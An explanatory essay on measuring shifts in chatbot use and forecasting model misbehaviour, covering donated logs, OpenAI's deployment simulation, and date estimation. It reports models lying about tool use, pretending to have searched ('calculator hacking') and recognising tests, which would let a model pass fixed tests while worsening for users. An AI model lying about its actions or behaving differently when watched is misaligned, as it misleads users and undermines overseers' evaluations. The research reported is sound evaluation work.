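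Studies that ask people to donate their chat logs give some idea of who agrees. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 users of Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, donated theirs. People who had used the service for longer were more likely to donate. The researchers adjusted for this with a Heckman selection model, which estimates the chance of donating alongside the outcome of interest. Participants could also remove sensitive passages before donating. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found almost no difference in how much donors and non-donors used ChatGPT, with medians of 0.252 and 0.259 conversations a day. But everyone in that comparison was an established user whom the researchers had already selected. Donors and non-donors could also discuss different topics even if they use ChatGPT about equally often.

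Public collections of conversations differ even more. WildChat's users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish their conversations. According to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), the largest version of WildChat has 2.6 million users with an average of 1.8 conversations each. The same study collected donated histories from 300 people, who needed at least 100 conversations to take part and averaged 461. *ShareChat* (2025) contains conversations that users chose to share through public links. More than 70% are with ChatGPT and less than 1% with Claude, and the collection periods differ between services. An analyst who used one of these collections for last year and another for this year would find a large change in use even if there had been none. None of the collections include people who don't use chatbots, a gap that *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025) describes.

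### Forecasting misbehaviour from old conversations

Williams and colleagues used their logs to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. Their method, deployment simulation, has four steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Let the new model write the next answer.
3. Have a grader, also a language model, label each kind of misbehaviour. The share of answers with a label is the forecast.
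4. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations and compare.

The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven concerned content that the model should not produce, such as hate or help with self-harm, and nine mostly concerned deceptive or uncooperative behaviour, such as inventing facts. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before its release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

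The table shows five of the categories, as cases per 100,000 answers:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This was 21 times as common as forecast, while assuming that GPT-5.2's rate would continue would have been off by a factor of 3.2. The method is better at finding this behaviour than at predicting its frequency, since an audit of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations would have revealed it before that model's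 release.

Over all 20 categories, the simulation's forecasts did not beat the assumption that nothing would change. They were closer in 11 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. (The first blinded analysis had favoured the simulation, but only because someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.) The simulation did better in eight of the 11 categories where the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine where it changed less. It therefore helps most in categories with larger changes, but a developer does not know beforehand which categories those will be.

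The forecasts look more accurate when measured by correlation. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some misbehaviours are always much more common than others, so an earlier model's rates also correlate well with a new model's. In the published figures, GPT-5.4's observed rates have a correlation of 0.88 with the forecasts and 0.87 with GPT-5.2's observed rates.

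Williams and colleagues also tested whether the simulation could predict the direction of a change. They compared it with OpenAI's existing test, which covers nine of the disallowed-content categories and uses "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in seven (54%).

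Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts were in one category, extremism, where the prompts never produced an unsafe answer and so predicted no change each time. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten comparisons and the challenging prompts in seven. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. The simulation still did better in both cases, but by a smaller margin than 92% against 54%.

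OpenAI has begun to use the method in its reviews before release, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

### Separating the users from the simulation

A forecast can fail because users have started to ask different things, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran the simulation again after release, starting from GPT-5.4's own conversations. The error is then a product of two ratios:

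forecast / observed = (simulated from old prompts / simulated from new prompts) × (simulated from new prompts / observed)

In the first ratio, the model and the simulation are the same, so only the prompts differ. In the second, the prompts come from the same deployment, so the difference comes from the simulation. If the forecast is 20 cases, the simulation from new prompts gives 40, and the observed number is 20, the forecast matches the observed number only because two errors, each by a factor of two, cancel.

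For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the simulation. If the simulation had matched real use perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated answers and the software that serves users, and they have since corrected it.

This helps forecasting, because correcting software is easier than predicting users' behaviour. But a 2.5-fold error is still larger than the doubling of dose questions that the assistant's developer wants to detect. The error also comes from a single pair of releases, so the change in prompts could matter more next time.

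Tools are harder to simulate, because their results depend on files and websites that may have changed. Williams and colleagues tried imitating the tools with another language model, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model was then shown pairs of real and simulated sessions, and at first it mistook the simulated one for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the imitating model had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services.

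A developer can look for the cause of a change by running earlier questions through the new version of a model. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) uses repeated fixed prompts to measure how a model's answers vary, so changes in what users ask don't affect the comparison. Suppose the share of wrong answers about doses rises from 5% last month to 10% this month, after an update. If the new version gets 6% of last month's questions wrong and 10% of this month's, most of the rise comes from the change in questions.

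### Changes while the model stays in use

Misbehaviour rates also changed from week to week under a single release. For the typical category, Williams and colleagues found more variation within a release than between one release and the next, but the difference between releases was larger for the categories that varied most. Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent conversations may give better forecasts than the longer historical periods they used.

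However, this variation also reflects changes that OpenAI made while each model was in use, including updates to the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation). Some of it must also be due to chance. The sample for GPT-5 has about 200,000 conversations over nearly 14 weeks, or roughly 14,500 a week. Unsafe answers about self-harm occurred at a rate of 5.6 per 100,000, so an average week would contain fewer than one. The weekly rate could therefore go from zero to twice the average by chance alone.

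The method is also likely to miss rare failures. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in one million simulated conversations.

### What outsiders can learn from public conversations

Independent evaluators usually cannot get private logs, as OpenAI acknowledges in a companion post. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their forecasts with 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three models. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when people were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

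The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, when guessing would give 50%. That is accurate enough for an outsider to learn roughly which failures are common, but not to detect that a failure rate has doubled. The graders for deceptive behaviour also read the model's private reasoning, which outsiders can rarely see. Without it, the average error in those categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, although the difference was not statistically significant.

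### Why another study found much larger effects

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, report that even moderate changes in prompts are associated with large drops in performance, with an "average loss" of 73%. They too used WildChat. Their framework, LENS, has 192 settings in which a model trained on one group of prompts is tested on another. The groups differ in time, location, or how early people started using the service and how heavily they used it.

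For each setting, they fine-tuned (further trained) two copies of the same small model, one on examples from the old group and the other, which they call the oracle, on examples from the group that supplied the test prompts. GPT-4o then judged which copy gave the better answer. With three base models and 27 sets of old prompts, this required 81 fine-tuned models in addition to the oracles.

The loss is the percentage of these contests that the model with the old training data lost. It does not mean that answers became 73% worse, because a model could lose nearly every contest by a small margin, for example if both answers give the right dose but the oracle's is better organised.

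The table gives averages over the three base models. The similarity score is MAUVE, which runs from 0 to 1. Random samples of the same prompts scored 0.96. The results don't quite add up to 100%.

| Difference between the groups | Similarity of prompts | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

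When only time had passed, the old training data did nearly as well as the new. The 73% comes mostly from the other two comparisons.

Prompts differed less between types of user than between periods, but the losses were twice as high, so the similarity of the prompts does not explain this pattern. One likely reason is that the oracle for a later period was also trained on all the earlier periods, so the two models shared much of their training data. The oracles for types of user and locations had no such overlap. Seegmiller and Preum also noticed that heavy users often reuse a template with small changes. They removed identical prompts, but an oracle may still have trained on near-copies of the test questions, which would give it an advantage that has little to do with a change in use.

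The two studies can both be right. Williams and colleagues kept the model fixed, changed the prompts, and counted rare failures. Seegmiller and Preum kept the test prompts fixed, changed the training data, and counted which answer a judge preferred. The conversations in the OpenAI study came from one product a few weeks or months apart, while LENS compared places as different as California and Tokyo. A large commercial model has also had far more varied training than a small model fine-tuned on at most 10,000 examples.

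The OpenAI result is more useful to the assistant's developer for judging whether last month's conversations can predict next month's errors. LENS is more relevant to someone who wants to train a small model on one group of users and offer it to another. Neither study tested an alarm, so neither shows how quickly one would detect a change in use.

### How little one conversation shows

Suppose a user asks the assistant during a conversation how much paracetamol to take. Before the question, there was a 5% chance that the share of dose questions had recently doubled from 2% to 4%. A dose question is twice as likely if the share has doubled, so the likelihood ratio is two. The question therefore raises the odds of a doubling from 0.053 to 0.105, and the probability from 5% to 9.5%. If the user had asked for a recipe instead, the probability would have fallen to 4.9%.

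If the share of dose questions rises from p₀ to p₁, a single dose question favors the change by a likelihood ratio of only p₁/p₀, however strange the request seems. Further questions from the same user add little evidence. If a nurse asks about ten drugs in a row, the questions are not independent, and multiplying their ratios would wrongly turn two-to-one evidence into 1,024 to one.

Knowing more about the conversation can make the question less informative. Suppose the share of conversations about doses could have doubled only because the carers' app grew from 20% to 60% of all conversations, while the share stayed at 6% within the app and 1% elsewhere. If the system prompt reveals that the user is in the carers' app, that alone is three-to-one evidence that the app grew. A question about doses then adds nothing, because carers ask about doses as often as before.

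The developer can combine data from many conversations. If the assistant recorded only whether each conversation concerned a dose, the weekly total would be about 1,000 and would typically vary by about 31 by chance. A doubling would be obvious within a day, and the developer could apply the sequential tests described earlier to the counts. The counts would still depend on consent and on a labeller that may itself change.

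An unusual request can be much better evidence of a specific event. Suppose a parent writes that a children's paracetamol syrup has been recalled. Assume the prior probability of such a recall is one in 1,000, and that one conversation in 2,000 would mention it if it had happened. If it hadn't, one in 100,000 would mention it anyway because of rumours and confusion with other products. The likelihood ratio is 50, but recalls are so rare that the probability of one is still only 4.8%.

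A search can provide far more evidence than another message from the same person. Suppose the assistant searches the regulator's website. If the recall is real, it finds a matching notice 90% of the time. If the recall isn't real, it finds a misleading notice, perhaps about an older recall, 1% of the time. Finding a notice raises the probability that the recall is real from 4.8% to 82%, while finding none lowers it to 0.5%.

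Search results are also selected, because a search for recalls will return recalls, and the 1% has to allow for this. A notice that the parent pastes into the conversation is weaker evidence than one the assistant finds, since a parent who believed a false rumour might well have copied the notice from the same place.

### Telling a test from real use

A model may also have to infer whether a real person is writing. This affects monitoring because a model that behaves differently in tests could pass a fixed set of test questions every week while its answers to users get worse.

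*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones and asked which were tests. The chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one ranged from 76% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

Which model wrote the answers accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like the real conversations seemed. Every judge rated conversations with Claude's answers as more realistic than those with answers from GPT or Gemini models. The effect remained after the judge rewrote up to nine of the last messages. A new collection with more Claude conversations could therefore seem more realistic even if users wrote the same things. Li and colleagues also warn that public conversations probably don't match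 any one company's traffic.

Williams and colleagues, who could use real traffic, asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations as tests or real use. It correctly labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the conversations in each group of traditional tests, which often had obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It also mislabelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests. Many of these were with people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

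Even a model this accurate would usually be wrong when it labeled a conversation a test in ordinary use. It is about 18 times as likely to apply that label to a test as to an ordinary conversation (98.9% versus 5.38%). If one conversation in 1,000 is a test, a conversation labeled "test" has only a 1.8% chance of being one. If half are tests, as in many experiments, the chance is 95%.

These figures come from asking models directly, and models rarely raise the subject unprompted. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), classifiers trained on the internal activations of six models could tell test prompts from WildChat prompts, but more than 93.9% of the models' responses showed no sign that the model had recognised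 a test. A developer who looks only for such remarks may therefore underestimate how many tests a model can recognise.

Making tests more realistic may not fully prevent models from recognizing them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates clues in the technical surroundings from clues in the task itself. Nobody yet uses these models in some dangerous situations, so a task set in one of them is itself a reason to suspect a test.

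### Working out the date

People use a model for months or years after its training data ends. Suppose a company releases a model eight months after its training cutoff and keeps it in use for 16 months. If use is steady, the average conversation takes place 16 months after the cutoff. If a conversation contains no date, the best guess for the current date is therefore well after the cutoff.

Language models tend to guess too early a date for the present. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested this in two ways in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*. They asked models for the current year, and they had models continue phrases such as "In 2022 there", varying the year to find when the next verb changed from "was" to "is" or "will". The models they tested that had been trained to follow instructions placed the present within a year of the end of their training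 data by both measures. For 13 models without that training, the date from the verb test differed from the training cutoff by ten months on average.

A model cannot reliably correct this by adding a few months to its training cutoff, because its estimate of that date may be wrong. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compared the cutoffs given by models with those given by their developers. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model's answer was September 2022 and Anthropic's was April 2024. For Claude Sonnet 4, the dates were April 2024 and January 2025.

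The simplest remedy is to state the date in the system prompt, but this may not change everything the model does. In one small model that van Adrichem and colleagues trained to use such a prompt, stating a year changed the answer to match in 94.6% of 351 cases. It moved the switch between verb tenses to the right year in only 1.7%. Among larger models, the best result on verbs was 53.3%. Verb choice is a narrow test, but it shows that a model can name the right year and still write as if it were an earlier one.

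A wrong date can also distort test scores. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found that some Llama models lost accuracy when the system prompt gave a date in the distant past, partly because they refused to answer. With dates chosen to have a large effect, scores on two standard tests fell by 18.8 and 20.8 percentage points. Removing a line that stated the training cutoff reduced the falls to 7.3 and 3.1 points. These figures come from only 96 questions, and the other four model families tested showed no significant loss. Still, developers who compare scores over time should check which date each test supplied.

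Tool results can provide the date when the prompt does not. If a search returns a genuine article from October 2026, the current date cannot be earlier than that. Finding no newer articles is weaker evidence that the date is no later, because the search may have missed them. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that Google's model, which was offline and had training data only up to 2024, accused the researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery when he told it the year. It accepted the date once it could look up current information. This is only one anecdote, but a search result should count for more than a user's claim, since users sometimes try to mislead a model.

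Even an assistant that knows the right date can't tell from it what has changed since training. In the earlier example of the regulator who halves a maximum dose, the assistant can tell from the date only that its information is old. It needs to look up the current maximum before it answers, but it doesn't need to estimate how many other people are asking about the drug.
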